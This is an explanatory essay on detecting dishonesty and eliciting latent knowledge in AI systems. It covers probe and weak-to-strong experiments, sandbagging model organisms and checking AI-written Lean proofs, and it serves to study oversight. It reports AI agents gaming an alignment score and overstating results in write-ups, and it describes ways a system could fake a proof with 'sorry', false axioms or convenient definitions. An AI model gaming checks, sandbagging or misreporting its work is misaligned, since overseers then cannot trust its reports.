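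A lie detector might likewise learn to flag a model for contradicting what informed people think, instead of what the model itself thinks. Such a detector would catch the model that denied Fiji was a country, but it would pass "the code is safe" whenever the flaw was too subtle for any reviewer to find. It might also flag an honest warning about that flaw. The detector would then be an evaluation simulator itself, even if the model it was checking represented the truth accurately.

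More labelled examples would help only if they included cases where the truth, or what the model believes, differs from what people would think. Researchers can make a little more progress by training a probe on easy questions and testing it on hard ones, but somebody still has to know the answers to the hard ones.

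## Experiments that train on checkable questions and test on harder ones

Researchers can test whether honesty carries over to hard questions by using ones whose correct answers they know but withhold. They give a probe or a training method either correct answers to easy questions or unreliable answers to both easy and hard ones, then score it on the hard ones with the full answer key. For the engineer, this would mean training a system on short programs that the engineer can check and testing it on long ones that only specialists have managed to check. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the weak evaluator and that of the experts.

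Results often take the form of a share of the performance gap recovered:

(method's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score under weak or misleading supervision, and the ceiling is the score under supervision with correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a method that scores 75% recovers half the gap.

### Fake diamonds

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the guarded diamond example from the first ELK report into short Python programs. Each program begins with a vault that contains a diamond. Code for a protector and a robber then changes the vault, and three checks measure how shiny its contents are, how hard they are, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, all three checks pass even though the robber takes the diamond, because a rock of the same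 hardness stays behind and the protector has rewritten the shininess and description checks to always report a diamond.

The researchers wrote 29 easy types of action, which never make every check pass when the diamond is gone, and 76 harder types, some of which can. They trained a model to predict the checks' results on 5,000 programs that used only the easy actions and 20,000 that could use both. In a tenth of the 20,000, every check passed although the diamond was gone, but the detection methods had no labels identifying these programs. The methods had to use the model's internal knowledge to distinguish programs where the diamond was still there from those where the checks passed without it.

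One of the better methods looked for programs on which the checks disagreed. If the hardness check passes and the others fail, something has probably interfered with at least one check. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell these programs from the trusted ones, then used it to look for similar signs in programs that passed every check, which didn't require anyone to know where the diamond was. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did. None comes close to a probe trained on the right answers in the main text, though all four do in a summary table.

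Another of their datasets is closer to the engineer's problem. It contains functions that pass all the tests shown, though some of the functions are wrong. The methods could rely on the tests only for functions of four lines or fewer. No method did much better than the baselines. The models did badly even when trained on the right answers, so they may have lacked the knowledge the methods were trying to extract.

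### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made sure that their models had learned the right answers. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. With "Bob" in the prompt, a model would mark 21 + 34 = 65 as true and 21 + 34 = 55 as false.

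They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Sums were harder if they had larger numbers, and questions about cities were harder if the city was small. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%. The results varied a lot by subject, from 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in to only 40% on science questions.

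On Alice's questions, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's output. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, but some on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as the best one on questions like those it was trained on. An evaluator could apply this rule without knowing the answers to hard questions. However, the rule was chosen partly because middle layers had done better on the hidden answers, and an evaluator with no answer key would have to assume that this holds for other models and questions.

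The label-free probe from 2022, which looks for consistent answers to a statement and its negation, can train on the hard questions too. Doing so reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 54% to 15%.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one, but weaker evidence that a probe can find truths unknown to people. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection still applies. Informed people know the answers to all of Bob's hard questions, so a probe that tracked informed opinion would have scored just as well.

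### Weak models as teachers

Later in 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the evaluator's labels are often wrong (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). They trained small models on correct answers, had them label new questions, and trained much larger models on those labels, including the mistakes. The small models stood in for people and the large ones for a system that knows more than people do.

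The large models usually did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Results were worst on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the task most relevant to training chatbots. Students there typically recovered only about 10% of the gap.

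Burns and colleagues improved some of these results. On the language questions, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they improved results by having each model teach a slightly larger one. Neither technique worked on every task.

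A student can outperform its teacher only if it doesn't copy the teacher exactly. Friedl and colleagues proved that a training method with no bias towards honest systems may produce such a copy, an evaluation simulator, even if its feedback is always correct. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, perhaps because earlier training had made them familiar with the correct concept but not with the mistakes. With longer training, though, some students started copying the mistakes and became less accurate. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

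EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 sets of questions where there was room to improve. None of the changes EleutherAI tried made a reliable difference. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21, which could be due to chance. EleutherAI concluded that even when a model generalises in the right direction, someone has to verify that it has, using a better source of truth than ordinary human supervision.

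AI agents have since scored much higher. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people worked for seven days with small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Claude agents then raised this to 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The agents had access to an evaluation server, and calculating the share of the gap recovered requires the right answers, so an evaluator with only uncheckable questions could not repeat this search. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated.

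### Letting the model label the questions

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a teacher. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, then trains the model on them. The score for a set of labels is

α × Σ ln P(label | its question, all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions,

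where P is the model's own probability and α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can easily guess each label from the rest. The penalty for contradictions discourages trivial solutions, such as calling everything true.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts by giving random labels to about eight questions. At each step it picks a question, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels. It then repairs any contradictions and compares the new score with the old one. It keeps the change if the score has risen, and keeps it with probability e^(−d/T) if the score has fallen by d. T begins at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on, so a drop of 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step but only about a 2% chance at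 the thousandth. Early mistakes are therefore fairly easy to undo, and the method still worked moderately well when all of the initial labels were wrong.

| Task | With correct labels | With ICM labels | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | – |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | – |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
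| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 60% when people judged the posts |

The blog posts are the best stand-in for a knowledge gap in any of these experiments. People reading the posts could barely beat chance at guessing the bloggers' gender, but their guesses could be checked because the bloggers had stated it. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

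ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### Coherent and wrong

A more worrying failure can occur when the model knows the truth but something else stands out more. Suppose the engineer runs ICM on four programs. Programs 1 and 2 are tidy but have a subtle flaw, and programs 3 and 4 are messy but sound. The correct answers to "Is it safe?" are no, no, yes, yes. Judging by tidiness would give yes, yes, no, no. Both sets of answers are internally consistent, since each answer is about a different program.

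Suppose the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 when shown the other three. With α at 50, the correct set scores 50 × 4 × ln 0.8, or about −44.6. If tidiness is easier to spot, the model might give each label in the wrong set a probability of 0.95, and that set would score 50 × 4 × ln 0.95, or about −10.3. ICM would then favour the wrong set, even if the model could find the flaw when asked to look for it. Checking the labels for coherence would filter out scattered mistakes, such as yes, no, yes, no, but not a mistake that follows a simple rule.

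*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It includes a theorem that methods of this kind succeed when the model's expectations before the extra training approximate the process that produced the data well. A model trained on human text may meet that condition for school maths. Nobody knows whether it does for the flaws that human reviewers miss.

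Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the problem directly with several label-free methods and with probes trained on easy questions. They included a method related to ICM that takes less compute, in which the model's predictions from one round serve as examples in the next, but they did not run ICM. When they added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation had less effect, and changing the tense of the solution had hardly any. In another test, the task was to judge whether public statements, including politicians' statements, were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

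They also tested methods on computer commands, some of them malicious. Most real collections of commands are almost entirely safe, so in some runs 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe too. In those runs, only one method had an AUROC above 0.75. It was a probe trained on an unrelated, easily checked task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

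Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to their verdicts on the opinions as to those on the maths, so an engineer could not rely on that confidence to tell which verdicts were well founded. Without an answer key, all these failures could go unnoticed until they caused serious harm.

Many of the same researchers asked why ICM had done so well. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed a model a few example questions with random labels. This alone recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labeled ones, apparently because the examples showed the model what kind of task it was doing. Repeatedly reusing the model's own predictions and removing contradictions recovered 83–100%.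 Matching the results from correct labels is therefore fairly easy on these tasks.

They also found that the test on common misconceptions had leaked information from the answer key into ICM, a method meant to work without it. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. ICM's consistency rule required answers to have the same label if they had the same label in the key. Once the model correctly labelled one of these answers false, the rule required the others to be labelled false too.

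Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. With around 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the simple label-free methods gained less or nothing. They did not test ICM at that scale. They suggest that more training teaches the model new things as well as drawing out what it already knows.

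### The limits of stand-in evaluators

In all these experiments, the questions that are hard for the stand-in evaluator are still within human knowledge. A small model may be unable to judge a science question, but the large model has probably read people discussing the subject. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and warn that it may make their results too optimistic. The concept the method looks for, such as "correct" or "capital city", is already in the text, so the method only has to identify it. If a system sorted programs by a property that no person had ever described, human text could not have supplied the concept.

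Burns and colleagues tried to reduce the leakage by using image models. They took newer models that had learned from images without any labels and trained them on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier. The newer models became much more accurate than AlexNet. This suggests that a model can generalise well from poor labels without having seen people use the concept. But the categories were human ones, and people could check the answers.

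The stand-in evaluators also make different kinds of mistakes than people do. A model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people think but very little predicting a small model's errors, so it may be less likely to become an evaluation simulator in these experiments than with human evaluators. Using people as the weak teachers would help, and Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models.

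Most of the models in these experiments also have no incentive to resist detection. The Bob models make their mistakes because of a name in the prompt, and nobody trained them to hide the truth from a probe. Canavan and colleagues state that they did not study systems that might deliberately interfere with the methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) addresses models trained to sandbag, and notes that ordinary prompting or further training easily recovers the hidden abilities of earlier models of this kind. When abilities are this easy to recover, a method's success may only show that the model was an easy test. The paper proposes that a useful test model should underperform only where its overseer would also fail, since that is how a system would avoid being caught. The model should still be able to produce the correct solution, so that researchers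 know there is something to find.

Questions that someone can settle later, without relying on the system, would give better evidence about facts that no person knows. Suppose a system and experienced engineers each judge whether 200 programs are safe. The researchers fix their method and seal its answers. A year later, new proofs or much more extensive testing establish which programs are safe and show that the engineers were wrong about 40 of them.

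Only those 40 can separate an honest system from one that simulates the engineers, because the simulator would get them all wrong. If the method got 36 right, it must have drawn on something other than the engineers' opinion. If it got only five right, the system might have been dishonest or might not have known the answers. To tell which, the researchers could train a copy on correct answers about similar programs and see how well it did on the 40. The test would be stronger if the system had been trained to conceal flaws and the researchers looking for them did not know how. Even then, the result would apply directly only to questions that somebody eventually settled.

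## Cases in which AI systems produce new knowledge

In nearly every experiment described so far, someone knew the right answers. When an AI system discovers something nobody knew, an evaluator has no reference answer to compare its claim with and loses other evidence too.

EleutherAI's judge could partly tell which "I don't know" replies were lies because it knew many of the same facts as the suspect. It would not know a new discovery, and what it did know might mislead it. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. A judge model that had learned from those papers might well have marked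 the refutation as false, and EleutherAI's detector would then have called it deceptive.

Researchers usually label lies by comparing a model's new answer with an earlier one, but there may also be no useful earlier answer in these cases. In September 2026, either company's model would probably have called the hypothesis unproven but widely believed. At the end of October, it could have called it false. These answers conflict only because the model had worked something out in between.

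Even a new claim can be easy to check, since checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. How much a check shows about the AI system's honesty depends on what the check tests.

### A proof that a computer can check

Solutions to 3-SAT, the problem behind the hypothesis, are easier to check than to find. The task is to determine whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list. One condition might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". Anyone can test a proposed setting quickly, but finding one that works by trial and error can take 2ⁿ attempts.

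Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the exact claim. According to the hypothesis, there is some number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI's algorithm needs only

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))),

multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. The letter O hides a constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰, 0.13n when n is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and 0.02n when n is 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Whatever value of c someone proposes, the exponent eventually drops below cn, so the hypothesis is false.

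Anthropic's model found a similar algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Anthropic published the algorithm with the label "Human understanding: some parts". This was responsible because both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to take years. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

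Lean passes every finished proof to a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. The kernel applies the same test whether or not the system that wrote the proof is deceptive. An engineer with a formal proof that some code is safe therefore doesn't need to know what the system believed when it wrote the proof, or whether it wanted the engineer to release the code.

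Machine-checking an AI system's proofs works only if the system can't get the checker to accept an invalid one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group and recommends stronger checks for less trusted authors.

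The simplest way to fake a proof in Lean is to use the command "sorry", which lets an author skip part of the proof. Authors can also add false axioms. Listing every axiom that the proof uses exposes both. A more sophisticated trick is to write code that adds a theorem without the kernel checking it while Lean is building the project, so a second tool replays the stored proof from the beginning. For the strictest check, a person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file before looking at the proof. A program called comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

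The kernel itself might have a bug. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run several checkers by different programmers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. The Lean community used it in November on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics until then.

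### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but people have to check that it is the one they wanted. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

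A statement that is true for the wrong reason is more dangerous than a false one, which nobody can prove. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, by convention, 0 − 1 equals 0 in its natural numbers. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a customer's balance never falls below zero, and an AI system writes the balance as a natural number. The proof will pass every check, because withdrawing 5 from a balance of 3 leaves 0, but it would not show whether the real program lets customers overdraw. Lean would accept the proof whether the system chose natural numbers by mistake or in order to pass.

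The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* requires an expert to confirm the statement being proved unless it is already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose maintainers have checked the statements of many famous problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, but the Lean community only had to show that it proved the statement already in Mathlib. They did this within a day, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

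Other statements are much longer. Another AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Understanding what it proved requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable if the likely mistakes would make the theorem false, as with Fermat, but a proof is weaker evidence if the system can choose its own definitions and benefits from making the theorem easy.

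The Lean code published with a paper sometimes leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not promised that the code would cover the main theorems. The description "with Lean code" was accurate, but a reader could wrongly assume from it that Lean had checked the main theorem.

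OpenAI's Lean theorem refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a slightly slower algorithm than the one in OpenAI's paper, with (log log n)² in the exponent instead of log log n. The slower algorithm still refutes the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for this weaker bound.

Other copies of the models that wrote Anthropic's proof compared the Lean version with the printed one. Their agreement adds little assurance that the two match, since copies of one model share mistakes. Anthropic kept the file with the theorem's statement short so that people could read it. Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand. Another volunteer noticed that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine while the papers described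 an ordinary computer, and used Claude agents to write most of the missing step in Lean.

The written explanation of a theorem can be wrong even when the theorem is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem, so the AI can replace a faulty step with a different one. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down, and that the Lean proof doesn't match the written argument. The theorem still holds, but a mathematician who studies the written version could learn a method that doesn't work.

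### What a correct proof can leave out

A proof can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. Szeider worked out how large a problem has to be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than try every setting of the switches. The paper does not give this number. For the version that reaches the main theorem's speed, it is about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a problem big enough for the algorithm to help.

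Someone who manages software that relies on 3-SAT being hard might read "refuted" and start replacing the software. They couldn't discover their mistake from the Lean proof, because it doesn't cover practical input sizes. I doubt the model left this out to deceive anyone. Theoretical computer scientists often ignore the input size at which a result starts to matter in practice, and a model trained on their papers would learn to do the same. But Lean would also have accepted the proof if the model had worked out that size and hidden it.

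Readers of published proofs also don't see the problems a system failed to solve. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried before the October release. These failures don't make the proofs less valid, but they matter a good deal to someone deciding how far to trust the system's next unproved conjecture.

People can come to understand a proof after it is found. Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler version of the argument that gave up some speed. Understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take longer. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have very little idea why. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who produced the proof with Claude, released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

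### Designs that a laboratory can test

Most scientific claims have no formal proof, but experiments can test them in ways the AI system does not control. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes using general-purpose language models to design new proteins that would attach to chosen target molecules, as many drugs do. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, from UA.News, reports that about 11% of the designs bound.

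A success rate of 11% is useful in a laboratory that can test every design. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a chemist who tests 20 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. The same rate would be terrible for safety reviews of code, where the engineer can't tell the good answers from the bad.

The test shows whether the protein binds, but not whether the model told the chemist what it believed about the protein. Suppose a model describes each of 100 designs as 60% likely to bind, and 11 bind. Its forecasts were far too high, but it may have believed them. The chemist could learn more by asking the model which 20 designs to make on a smaller budget. If nine of the 11 successes are among those 20, the model could tell the designs apart much better than its identical forecasts suggested. It might have been concealing what it knew, or it might be bad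 at expressing what it knew as probabilities.

Even when a designed protein works, the model's explanation of why it works needs a separate test. The model might attribute the binding to one loop of the protein when another part is responsible. The chemist could alter the loop and measure the binding again. If the protein still binds just as well, the explanation was probably wrong, though this would not show whether the model believed it.

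### Where a discovery came from

When an AI company announces a discovery, it also makes a claim about how the discovery was made, which proof checkers and laboratories can't test. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Because the earlier solutions were public, Bloom could show that the mathematics, though sound, was not new.

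If the earlier work is unpublished, outsiders have much less evidence to judge by. OpenAI's result about fluid flow led to a dispute over unpublished work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations, according to Scientific American. The Lean proof can't help settle the dispute, because it would be the same whoever had the idea. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

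A second dispute began the same month, after Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists now use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

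*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in The New York Times, includes Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen team's work could not have reached the agents through training or through the biology team. Neither statement addresses Mestre's point about human guidance.

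Two groups can make the same discovery independently. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found their 3-SAT algorithms on the same day. To decide between coincidence, leakage and human guidance, an investigator would need the instructions people gave the agents, the agents' logs, and records of what Claude was trained on. It would also help to rerun the search with a model that finished training before the Copenhagen team did its work. Asking Claude would not help much, because a model generally can't tell which text it learned something from. It could honestly but wrongly deny having seen the earlier work.

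### Research that people have to judge

AI agents increasingly do research whose results come as a written report, with no theorem to check and no single measurement that could confirm the findings. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results.

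This task still had a reference point, because people had already invented a good method and knew how much it gained. Without that reference point, an evaluator could still rerun the experiments and measure the models' gains. But the evaluator would be less likely to notice that a much better method existed, and more likely to believe a write-up that presented a small gain as a breakthrough.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. The agents worked on two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. They did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. That earlier work made these researchers unusually good judges, and nobody would be as well placed to find the flaws in an answer to a question that no person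 had studied.

An agent can give a false impression with accurate numbers by choosing which ones to report. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless ideas, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. If the agent reports only that one, every number in its report may be correct, but the reader will think the evidence is stronger than it is. EleutherAI expects such selective reporting to become more important as agents take on longer tasks. The full record of experiments would reveal it, provided the evaluator can get that record from a source other than the agent.

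Some research claims, such as that one safety project is more promising than another, can't be settled by rerunning an experiment. In *TASTE*, from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the proposals in each of 92 pairs and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

A score of 60% on 92 pairs means about 55 correct answers, which coin tossing would match or beat about 4% of the time. Because the comparison included several models, the best of them had a fair chance of scoring that well by luck. More capable models have not done better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reported in November that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

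These scores are a reason not to use today's models as judges of AI research, but they do not show that the models lied about their preferences. The labels record expert opinion, and people would disagree with them on nearly a quarter of the pairs. A model could differ from the experts because its judgement is poor or because it noticed something they missed. It could also be choosing badly on purpose, and Mahran proved that an evaluator cannot rule this out from behaviour alone. Waiting to see which projects succeed would provide better evidence, but it would take years, and researchers rarely carry out rejected proposals.

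### Error, exaggeration or deception

An AI agent's report can overstate its results through error, exaggeration or deception. Suppose an agent tests a new method ten times, the method wins twice, and the agent reports "consistent improvement". The agent made an error if it misread the results and believes what it wrote. It exaggerated if its claim goes further than its evidence, perhaps out of a habit learned from published papers, which rarely understate their findings. It deceived the reader if it knew that the method usually failed and meant the reader to think otherwise.

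Epoch AI's result shows that the write-ups were too favourable, but it doesn't by itself show which of these explanations is correct. The table lists some further tests and the result to expect under each explanation.

| Test | Honest error | Habit of exaggerating | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's log | It never opened the failed runs, or misread them | It read them correctly, then used inflated wording | It read them correctly and planned to hide them |
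| Give the same data to a fresh copy with nothing to gain | The copy often makes the same mistake | The copy inflates the results too | The copy describes them accurately |
| Warn the agent that someone will rerun everything | Little change | Little change | It drops the claims that a rerun would expose |
| Compare many reports | Some understate the results | Most overstate them, whatever the stakes | Overstatement increases when it benefits the agent |

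None of these tests is conclusive on its own. A warning might make an honest agent more careful, so it might claim less even if it had not been deceiving anyone. A fresh copy might describe the data accurately because it reads a short table instead of days of accumulated notes. An agent that planned to deceive may not have written the plan in its log. An evaluator would have a much stronger case if several tests suggested deception, for example if the agent had correctly recorded eight failures, fresh copies reported them, and the agent left them out only when it expected nobody to look.

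These tests don't require the evaluator to know whether the new method works in general, but someone has to understand the agent's data well enough to tell whether it supports the agent's report. When an agent invents its own measurements or relies on a concept that humans have no name for, there may be no one who understands the data that well.

### Learning from a stronger chess player

People can also deal with a knowledge gap by learning what the system knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, published in PNAS in 2025. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by training only on games against itself, so it may have developed ideas that people lack.

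The researchers looked for these ideas in AlphaZero's internal activity. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations while choosing a move. The researchers compared its activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones, and searched for a direction that separated the two, much as a linear probe separates lies from honest answers. Each direction was an unnamed candidate concept, described only by the positions in which it was prominent.

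Many candidate concepts would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They checked whether a learner could pick up a concept by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then testing that version on new positions. They checked whether concepts were new to people by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

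Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts. Next they studied similar puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, without any explanation in words. Finally they solved a new set of puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

All four chess players improved, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each stage had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain is one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the type of position. Still, it is striking that a few examples could change how players who have spent their lives studying chess chose moves.

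The study offers some hope for the hardest kind of knowledge gap, in which the system has concepts that its evaluator lacks. The engineer whose AI system sorts programs by an unnamed property might learn to recognise that property from well-chosen examples, even if neither of them could define it. The engineer could then start to judge some of the system's answers directly. Such learning would probably be partial, since three of the four grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles.

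Learning from examples also requires a reason to trust the teacher. The puzzles measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned a bad habit from it would have scored well. This is a small worry in chess, because AlphaZero's training rewarded only the results of games, and anyone can test its ideas by playing them. But a system that reviews code might choose examples that teach the engineer to overlook a certain flaw. The engineer would then agree with the system more often and catch fewer of its lies, and would find out only when the programs failed.
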